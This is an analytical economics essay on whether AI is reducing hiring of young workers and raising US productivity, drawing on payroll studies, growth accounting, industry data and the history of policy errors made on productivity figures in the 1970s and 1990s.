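In both ADP's records and the linked wage records, the decline came mainly from fewer hires. Young workers in ADP's records left their jobs less often than before, whether through layoffs or resignations, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed fifth. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, similarly finds that fewer people were moving straight from outside the workforce into these jobs, and that the effect on the national unemployment rate was slight.

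Suppose 100 young people work in an occupation. Each year 30 percent of them quit, are promoted or grow out of the age group, and firms hire 30 replacements. Then AI takes over some routine work and firms hire only 24 a year. Employment falls to 94 after one year and 90 after two, and eventually settles at 80, though nobody has lost a job. Annual departures fall from 30 to 24 because there are fewer people to leave.

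The hiring rate (hires as a share of jobs) is misleading in the same example. It first drops from 30 to 24 percent, then returns to 30 percent once employment falls to 80, although firms still hire a fifth fewer people than before. Similarly, in the linked wage records, the hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had shrunk.

Layoffs leave more records than decisions not to hire. A laid-off worker can claim unemployment benefit, a wage record ends, and the employer may announce a reason. A job that a firm decides not to fill produces none of these. Samuel Tombs, an economist quoted by Allwork.Space (2025), points out that recent graduates looking for their first job cannot claim benefit, so unemployment is probably rising faster than the number of benefit claims. Unemployment rates by occupation, like the ones SIEPR compared, also leave out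 people who have never worked, because they have no previous occupation. A graduate who stops looking for work and goes back to university does not count as unemployed.

Economists can therefore measure missing hires only against an estimate of how many people firms would otherwise have hired. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published such an estimate. They found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted by the growth trend of 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs.

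White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder of the 1.5 million gap is growth that the old trend predicted but that did not happen, so the estimate is sensitive to the choice of trend. The gap disappears if white-collar jobs would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI.

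The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Their other evidence is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it barely changed in the broader economy.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

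The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Innovation Group published a critique by Iscenko and Curto Millet of the 16 percent finding (EIG 2026). SIEPR reports that new research dates the start of the hiring decline in exposed occupations to after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding controls for each rival explanation. The table shows the gap in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in ADP's records since 2018.

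| Control | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 |
| Share of postings offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, partly because the occupations they affect most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss the effect of rates on office jobs, because their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to mid-2025.

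Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties largely to low hiring across the economy, and notes that only about one in ten of them works in technology, about the same share as among graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar gaps when they left out technology firms or computer occupations.

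They also argue that a correction should have stopped once it had undone the boom. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in exposed occupations had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It had lost that whole gain by November 2022, and then it lost another 17 points. This is a good argument against over-hiring as the sole cause, but the same figures are also a problem for the AI explanation. The decline ran at roughly 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT and 0.4 points a month afterwards, so it did not speed up when the new technology arrived.

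The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Companies may value juniors less when they work remotely, because nobody sits beside them to teach them. Using Revelio's data, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same test on ADP's records and found that the link grew stronger. The two teams define junior workers differently, which may partly explain the disagreement. I don't think either result can count for much until someone resolves it.

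Controlling for degrees weakens the finding most, halving the gap. With all three controls, the remaining 8 points are no longer distinguishable from zero. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have grown warier of new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for degrees may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without that control as the ends of a range and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

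### Private data showed the gap first

| Data | Source | Date of study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish government records | Official | 2025 | No effect above 2 percent on earnings or hours |
| ADP payrolls | Private | August 2025 | Young workers fall behind in exposed occupations |
| US household survey | Official | October 2025 | Stability |
| Linked wage records | Official | Spring 2026 | Young workers' employment down 12 percent in exposed industries |
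| Revelio profiles | Private | From July 2026 | Gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers |
| American Community Survey | Official | August 2026 | Gap in office industries, none clear overall |
| Workplace job flows | Official | November 2026 | No clear link with exposure |

Private data showed apparent displacement first. The August 2025 paper used payroll data through July 2025. Tucker's study covers nearly the same period, to the second quarter of 2025, but came out in spring 2026.

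The official records could have shown the fall in hiring much earlier. If hires dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, the drop was in the linked wage records for early 2023, which were available by the end of that year after a delay of four to nine months. Publication lag was therefore a smaller obstacle than recognizing the drop. Someone had to think of comparing young workers in exposed industries with everyone else, and a few quarters of weak hiring after a pandemic would not have looked unusual.

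A drop that early is also hard to blame on AI, because only 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, according to Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls, the decline among entry-level workers did not become notable until 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. I find 2024 a more believable starting date, and it would mean that the change showed up in payroll records within about a year and a half.

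None of this has reached the headline statistics. The monthly job count and the unemployment rate showed a weak labour market with many possible causes, so the claim that official data show AI displacement early is wrong for the figures most policymakers watch. Linked wage records give the claim some support, but only for one age group. The employment studies do not measure output, so they cannot establish whether displacement appeared before productivity gains from the same change.

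## What growth accounting shows about productivity gains

Growth accounting splits growth in output per hour into parts that come from more equipment, a more skilled workforce, and everything else. The last part is called total factor productivity (TFP), and any gain from working better with AI should appear there.

### Splitting up output per hour

The basic TFP formula treats every hour of work alike, but it also matters who works the hours. If firms lay off their least experienced staff, the average remaining hour becomes more skilled, and an economist shouldn't mistake that for better technology. With growth in skill added, and $\alpha$ again for capital's share of income, growth in labour productivity is

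$$g_{\text{output}}-g_{\text{hours}}=\alpha\,(g_{\text{capital}}-g_{\text{hours}})+(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{skill}}+g_{\text{TFP}}$$

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this calculation every year for private businesses outside farming. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and hours grew 0.4 percent, so labour productivity grew 2.2 percent. Capital grew 2.7 percent, or 2.3 percent per hour, and contributed 0.9 points of that growth. Changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce contributed 0.4 points, which leaves 0.8 points for TFP after rounding.

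| Yearly average, percent | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| from capital per hour | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| from skill | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| from TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

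Labour productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for more than half of the difference. But TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, even as AI use spread beyond the 3.7 percent of firms that used it to produce goods or services in September 2023.

The 2025 estimate is also preliminary. BLS has investment data for only six broad types of asset for the latest year, compared with 90 for earlier years. Servers become obsolete quickly, so a dollar of servers has to earn more each year than a dollar of trucks. In a year of heavy server buying, grouping the two together probably understates capital's contribution and overstates TFP growth. The first TFP estimate for 2026 should come out next spring.

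### The case that AI gains are visible

The best-known case that productivity growth has picked up is Brynjolfsson's, published in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, days after BLS cut its estimate of 2025 job growth by 403,000. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument. Forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7 percent, yet employers had added few workers all year, so he inferred that each worker was producing much more. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase".

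Part of the argument failed within a week of publication, when the first official estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 1.4 percent, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. A government shutdown accounted for some of the shortfall. By late March, BLS put productivity growth at 2.1 percent for 2025 and 2.5 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Both figures are well above the comparison decade's average, also 1.4 percent, but that decade was unusually weak. The BLS average since 1987 is 2.0 percent.

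The missing jobs explain less of the productivity gain than the argument suggests. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as calling high output with much less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth". But removing 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of one percent of US payrolls, adds only roughly a quarter of a point to productivity growth, while his estimate of that growth was 1.3 points above the earlier average.

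Even that quarter of a point may partly be a measurement error. BLS corrects its payroll survey against tax records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the survey but leave them out of the tax records. The correction therefore removes people who are still working from the count. The number wrongly removed is unknown, but every 160,000 would make productivity look about 0.1 percent too high.

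Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The most recent quarter seems to fit such a trend. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), although the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 percent. The overall figure may be revised upward. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports that on November 25 the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter by 0.9 points to 4.3 percent. If the estimate of hours stays the same, productivity growth will rise by about a point.

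However, productivity had grown at a rate of only 1.4 percent in the previous quarter, and it grew 2.1 percent over the whole year. Growth also looked strong in the third quarter of 2025, at 5.2 percent, but was 1.6 percent in the next quarter after revisions. Because the series is so noisy, one strong quarter is weak evidence of a lasting gain and even weaker evidence of a particular cause.

Another approach estimates AI's contribution from how much people use it. The Economist calculates that the share of work hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent on tasks where people use it. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase by those gains gives 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth. The Economist calls this "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes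 that workers put every saved minute to good use. The estimate would account for at most a quarter of the 2.1 percent growth over the latest year.

### Software and the information sector

If AI raises productivity first where people use it most, gains should appear early in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Since 2010, these growth rates have averaged 7.7 and 1.2 percent.

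That is a large acceleration, but the sector has only 1.8 percent of US employment. If it produces around 6 percent of GDP, its six-point acceleration adds about 0.36 percentage points to national productivity growth, more than a third of the national pickup in the same comparison. Most of the sector's productivity increase came from higher output, since it cut only about 4 percent of its jobs over roughly the same period.

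But the sector contains companies that sell AI as well as companies that use it. A data centre produces a lot of output with few staff, so a boom in data centres raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody else in it works any better. The St. Louis Fed's measure doesn't subtract the contribution of capital, so it can't separate this effect from improvements in how people work.

Software publishers' output per hour rose 12.9 percent in 2025, after rising 4.0 percent in 2024, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). The two-year average of 8.4 percent is below the industry's average of 9.7 percent a year since 1987. Output rose 12.1 percent in 2025 while hours fell only 0.7 percent, so most of that year's productivity gain came from selling more rather than from cutting hours.

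Among the service industries in that release, productivity rose in 15 of 30 in 2025, which doesn't look like the start of a broad boom. It rose 11.3 percent in railways and fell 10.8 percent in wired telecommunications, so big one-year swings have many causes besides AI.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, has tested the idea across the whole private economy. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared industries in the top quarter for AI use with the rest, before and after 2021. They estimate that TFP grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster in the AI-intensive group than earlier trends would predict, and labour productivity 1.3 points faster.

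The averages behind those estimates make them much less impressive:

| Yearly growth, percent | To 2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

The method subtracts the change in other industries from the change in the AI-intensive ones. For labour productivity, almost the whole effect comes from a slump in the other industries, while the AI-intensive ones carried on as before. Part of that slump could be an after-effect of the pandemic, as businesses that had closed took staff back. Similarly, Highfill and Samuels found that AI-intensive industries used relatively less labour, but mainly because the others were adding so much.

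The TFP result is somewhat stronger, since TFP growth did speed up in AI-intensive industries. But it comes from only 11 industries observed for two years, and the estimate shrinks to 0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero, when Highfill and Samuels identify AI-intensive industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. They call the results preliminary.

### The case that spare workers explain the pickup

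A company that expects demand to recover may keep more staff than it needs because rehiring is expensive. Economists call this labour hoarding. Suppose a parts maker has 100 employees in 2021 but only enough work for 90. Over the next three years ten people leave, the company doesn't replace them, and it ships as many parts as before. Output per hour rises 11 percent without any new technology, and the gain ends once the spare staff are gone.

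Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 that this is most of what has happened since 2022. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, while output growth barely changed. Luck finds that the slowdown in labour input can account for the entire pickup in TFP.

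The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show what caused the rise in TFP growth. With labour's share of income at around 0.6, labour input growing 1.3 points more slowly should have slowed output growth by about 0.8 points. Output growth held up, so TFP growth rose by that much. An AI system that let firms do the same work with fewer people would produce the same numbers. Luck concedes this, so the case depends on three further pieces of evidence.

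Growth in capital input also fell in Luck's analysis, which would be odd in a boom that firms had created by investing in new technology. In the BLS figures it rose, from 2.4 percent a year in 2007–19 to 2.6 percent in 2019–25, but the earlier period includes the investment slump after the 2008 financial crisis, and Luck's baseline begins later. This evidence is fairly weak either way.

Luck also compares the recent productivity gains with earlier ones. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, compared with its usual 3 percent. Since 2022, productivity has risen because hours worked were weak, as it did after the recessions of 2001 and 2009. Luck adds that hours were still rising in the early years of office computers, while "today hours are falling". In the BLS data, hours fell 0.1 percent in 2024 but rose 0.4 percent in 2025. The comparison also assumes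 that AI would create new things to sell, as the internet did. If AI mainly replaced people, productivity would rise while output grew at its normal pace, which is roughly what Luck observes.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing industries. CSIS used six measures of AI exposure, one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries slowed their use of labour after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. A measure of how many extra workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in labour, even when Luck included each AI measure in the same regression.

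This is strong evidence against the idea that AI caused the pickup up to 2024. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) ranks retail trade and agriculture highest for TFP growth in 2024, and neither was an obvious AI leader.

The evidence for hoarding has two gaps. First, the regressions link over-retention to later cuts in labour, and Luck infers the link to productivity from that result. Second, errors in the data could create some of the pattern. If the statistics overstated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to hoard labour that year and cut it later, when the numbers returned to normal. Hoarding is also a less convincing explanation for later years. A firm that kept spare staff through 2021 could well have shed them by 2024, but it is less plausible that it was still shedding them in 2026.

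The biggest limitation is that the industry data stop in 2024. Even in late 2025, only about 10 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so a test on earlier data would probably find no effect even if AI was about to have a large one. BLS has since published *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025, so economists can now extend the test by a year.

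### Adjusting for how hard people work

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP meant to exclude changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Ordinary TFP rises when a factory runs its machines for an extra shift, or when its staff work faster because orders are up. The adjusted measure grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent, CSIS reports.

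Capital and skill together contributed 1.3 points to labour productivity growth in 2025, so about one more point must have come from people and machines working harder. Nobody can observe effort directly, so economists infer it from signs such as longer working hours. This makes the 0.07 estimate of technology's contribution uncertain, and a poor basis for saying that technology contributed nothing.

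The adjusted figure is only partly independent confirmation of the labor-hoarding explanation, though Luck presents it as independent. When a firm stops hoarding labor, the remaining workers have more to do, and the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of greater effort per hour. The two results could therefore reflect the same change.

Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from timing, since the pickup in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. The slowdown in TFP growth after 2023 in the BLS accounts is consistent with this. The timing is good evidence about what started the pickup but weaker evidence about 2026, because an old cause can fade while a new one takes over, with little change in the total. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship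 for the economy as a whole but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

### Manufacturers that lost first and gained later

National totals can't show whether productivity dips at firms that adopt AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, 2025) examines this using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity and profit at first. They had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut staff. Those that had adopted before 2017 grew faster in later years.

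The losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as routines for monitoring production, which suggests the technology disrupted methods that had been working. This is the early loss from reorganisation that the J-curve describes, observed inside plants for the first time on this scale.

This is the most direct support for the timing hypothesis in the growth-accounting literature. The plants cut jobs and had lower productivity at the same time, and the gain came years later. This evidence has at least two limits. The later gain is for adopters that survived, so it leaves out any that the dip put out of business. The data also end before ChatGPT, when factory AI meant technologies such as machine vision. A language model that a firm rents by the month may need less reorganisation than a camera system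 on an assembly line.

Surveys of executives suggest a different pattern for more recent AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives report productivity gains from AI, but the measured gains are smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seem to come mostly from innovation and demand, not from cutting costs. Firms like these would show higher output before any job losses, which would contradict the hypothesis.

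### Where AI appears in GDP

Growth accounting can divide up only the output that statisticians record. Highfill and Samuels note that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so each AI transaction is recorded under whichever heading fits it.

| Transaction | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| A business pays for an AI service | A running cost for the buyer and output for the seller |
| A consumer pays for a subscription | Consumer spending |
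| A consumer uses a free chatbot | Nothing, apart from any advertising |
| A company develops software for its own use | Investment, valued at what the work cost |
| A company buys imported chips for a data centre | Investment, cancelled out by imports |
| A company cleans and organises its own data | Mostly a running cost |

Whether spending counts as a cost or as investment can change measured productivity a lot. If statisticians treat the $1 billion a laboratory spends building a model as investment, GDP includes it in the year of the work. If they treat it as a running cost, GDP includes nothing until customers pay to use the model. The United States did not count software as investment until 1999. The latest international rules for national accounts, adopted in 2025, also treat data as an asset, so some spending now counted as a cost will become investment as countries apply the rules.

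Buying chips raises capital even when it doesn't raise GDP. This lowers measured TFP in the short run, because the equipment adds no output until the data centre is running. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment supplied about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Any such estimate overstates AI's contribution to American output unless it subtracts imported equipment.

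Some gains are also counted in the wrong industry. The company that sells booking software to dentists produced $100,000 a week with 680 hours of work after it cut three support jobs. Suppose it pays $2,000 a week for the AI system. After subtracting what it buys, its output falls to $98,000 and its productivity falls from $147 an hour to $144. The other $2,000 counts as the AI company's output, and that company is probably in the information sector. So some of the sector's 13.7 percent gain could come from savings in dental software, banking or law.

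### Prices, quality and free services

To measure real output, statisticians have to remove price changes, and AI prices are hard to track because the product keeps improving. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Suppose a customer spends $100 in both years and gets three times as much useful work in the second. An accurate price index would fall by two-thirds, and real output would triple. An index that tracked only the monthly fee would show no change. Ordinary software prices may also have risen partly because vendors added AI features, and if statisticians miss that improvement, they will record some real growth as inflation.

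For AI services that one American business sells to another, this error mostly cancels out in GDP. The statistics understate the seller's output and the buyer's purchases by the same amount, so they wrongly credit some of the AI industry's TFP to its customers. The error doesn't cancel out for AI services that are sold to consumers, exported or counted as investment.

Free services account for the largest gap in the measurements. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The answers imply that it was worth about $97 billion to consumers in 2024 beyond what they paid, or about a third of one percent of GDP. The figure measures benefit rather than production, and GDP leaves out such benefits for paid products too. For example, GDP includes what people pay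 for running water but not the large sum many would want for going without it.

Economists who doubt that mismeasurement hides a boom have an old and good reply, which is that statistics missed things before AI as well. If they miss 5 percent of output every year, measured growth is correct. Only a rise in the missing share matters:

$$g_{\text{true}}\approx g_{\text{measured}}+\Delta(\text{missing share})$$

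In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) disputed claims that unmeasured gains from smartphones and free internet services explained the productivity slowdown after 2004. He put the output lost to the slowdown at about $3 trillion, far more than any estimate of what those services were worth. Hidden investment doesn't explain the slowdown either, since correcting for it makes the slowdown larger.

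Unmeasured output would also have to be very large to hide a big productivity gain from AI. To hide a full percentage point of productivity growth in a $30 trillion economy, it would have to rise by about $300 billion every year. That is about three times what Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate generative AI was worth to American consumers in all of 2024.

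## Past policy made on late productivity data

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers for decades, but growth in output per hour had slowed. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) puts that growth at about 3 percent a year up to the mid-1960s and 1.5 percent in the 1970s. While economists debated this "productivity paradox", central bankers had to set interest rates using the figures they had.

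### From electric motors to computers

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compares computers with electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners built several floors so that machines could stand close to the shaft. When electricity arrived, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. Few owners would demolish a sound factory to do this, so the change took decades.

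Electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power in 1904, eight years after the power line from Niagara Falls opened, according to Esposito and Zhang. In David's account, they did not supply more than half until the early 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's first power station, and manufacturing productivity took off at the same time. This is good evidence that a slow start can precede a large gain, but weak evidence that any particular slow start will lead to one, because David chose a technology that had already succeeded.

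Computers eventually raised measured productivity. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, reports that output per hour grew 3.6 percent a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7 percent before. Growth then fell back to its old rate, but output per hour stayed about 14 percent above the old trend. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, trace much of the boom to falling chip prices. Two leading studies they review attribute about three-fifths of the acceleration to extra capital per hour worked, and about four-fifths of that share to computers, software and communications equipment.

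When productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some economists again suspected the statistics, but Syverson found that smartphones and free online services were worth far too little to explain the slowdown. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that statisticians had understated improvements in computer hardware both before and after the slowdown began. Because the United States made more of that hardware in 1995–2004 than afterwards, the error hid more growth in the boom years, and correcting it made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse.

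### How a productivity error reaches interest rates

Central banks raise interest rates when the economy is producing more than it can sustain without rising inflation, and cut them when it is producing less. Economists call the sustainable level potential output. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual and potential output, so a negative gap means slack. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for the Federal Reserve's policy rate:

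$$R = 2 + \pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}y$$

Here $R$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the output gap, all in percent. The rule assumes an inflation target of 2 percent and a normal interest rate of 2 percent after inflation.

If inflation is 6 percent and output is 2 percent below potential, the rule gives an interest rate of $2+6+2-1=9$ percent. If officials mistakenly think output is 6 percent below potential, they get $2+6+2-3=7$ percent, so their 4-point error in the gap lowers the rate by 2 points.

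Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it, partly from trend productivity growth. A small error in that trend adds up over time. If trend growth falls by one percentage point and officials don't notice for four years, they overestimate potential output by about 4 percent, which is enough to cause the error in the example.

A lasting error in measuring the gap also has a lasting effect on inflation. Under the rule, inflation settles when the interest rate is again 2 points above it, which requires $\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi-2)+\tfrac{1}{2}y=0$, or $\pi=2-y$, where $y$ is the gap officials measure. If they always measure a gap of −6 percent when the true gap is zero, inflation settles at 8 percent.

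### The 1970s: a slowdown that officials missed

Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, calculated the interest rate that Taylor's rule would have given in each quarter from late 1968 to 1979, using only government figures published by then. The results were close to the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. With the figures as they stood in 1999, the rule gives much higher rates for most of the decade. So an official who followed the rule could still have made roughly the same mistakes.

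The largest error was in the output gap. Compared with the 1999 estimates, the official figures overstated slack by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975, which lowered the rule's interest rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 in 1975. Published inflation was also more than a point too low in the two years before prices rose sharply in 1974. Because the rule raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, this error lowered the rate by at least another 1.5 points.

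Orphanides traces the gap error to three sources:

- **Trend growth.** In 1970 the government assumed that potential output was growing 4.3 percent a year. It cut the figure to 4 percent in 1974 and to 3 percent in 1979. Actual output growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8 percent.
- **The natural rate of unemployment**, meaning the lowest rate that does not push up inflation. Officials assumed 4 percent, and a later official estimate is about 6. By the rule of thumb of the time, each point of unemployment corresponded to 3 points of output, so this could account for 6 points of imaginary slack.
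- **Output itself.** The first figures understated growth between late 1971 and late 1974 by 3 percentage points. Errors of this kind may account for up to 5 points of the gap error in 1975.

Unemployment figures came out promptly each month, and officials took high unemployment as a sign of spare capacity. In August 1970 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee split six to six on whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because forecasts put output 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring. The committee eased, although inflation was above 4 percent.

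Whether officials could have known better is disputed. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, point out that by 1975 most published research put the natural rate of unemployment near 5.5 percent, compared with the official 4. At 3 points of output for each point of unemployment, the higher estimate implied 4.5 points less slack and an interest rate 2.25 points higher. Using the later estimate of 6.2 percent removes another 2.1 points of slack and adds about one point to the interest rate. They attribute this second part, which economists had not recognised at the time, to the productivity slowdown. By this rough reckoning, late recognition of the slowdown explains about a third of the error, and an outdated assumption about unemployment explains the rest.

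They also find that the Federal Reserve reacted to slack more strongly than Taylor's rule would have. When the perceived output gap is −10 percent, putting a weight of 0.7 on the gap instead of Taylor's 0.5 lowers the interest rate by another 2 percentage points.

By 1976 the Federal Reserve seems to have stopped believing the official estimate of the output gap. It kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule gave with the published figures. In January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by 4 points, exactly the correction that would justify a rate 2 points higher.

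### The 1990s: a gain the statistics had not yet recorded

Twenty years later the risk was that officials would raise interest rates too much. In 1996 unemployment was falling below 5.5 percent, the bottom of Federal Reserve staff's estimated range for the natural rate of unemployment. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first figures also showed four-quarter productivity growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. A substantial minority of the Fed's policy committee wanted to raise rates.

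Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, thought the productivity figures were wrong. Wessel (1996), in *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy*, quotes him asking, "why have our recent productivity data failed to register an improvement?" He persuaded the Fed's policy committee to hold its interest rate at 5.25 percent. Unemployment fell to 4.7 percent by December 1997, and inflation excluding food and energy continued to fall gradually.

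Unemployment of 4.7 percent was about a point below the middle of the staff's range. By then economists had lowered their rule of thumb to between 2 and 2.5 points of output for each point of unemployment, so output would have appeared to be 2 to 2.6 percent above potential. Under Taylor's rule, a gap of that size adds 1 to 1.3 points to the interest rate.

Later revisions mostly supported Greenspan. The table shows growth in output per hour as Edge and colleagues reconstructed it from reports published each January. (The first estimate for each year covers three quarters and assumes that the fourth continued at the same pace.)

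| Year | First estimate | As of January 1999 | As of January 2000 | As of January 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The estimate for 1996 more than tripled, but the estimates for 1995 and 1997 ended up lower than they began. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) reports that average productivity growth for 1989 to 1995 was also revised, from 0.89 percent in the data of September 1996 to 1.40 percent in February 2000 and 1.51 percent in June 2026. Part of the increase came from a 1999 decision to count software as investment.

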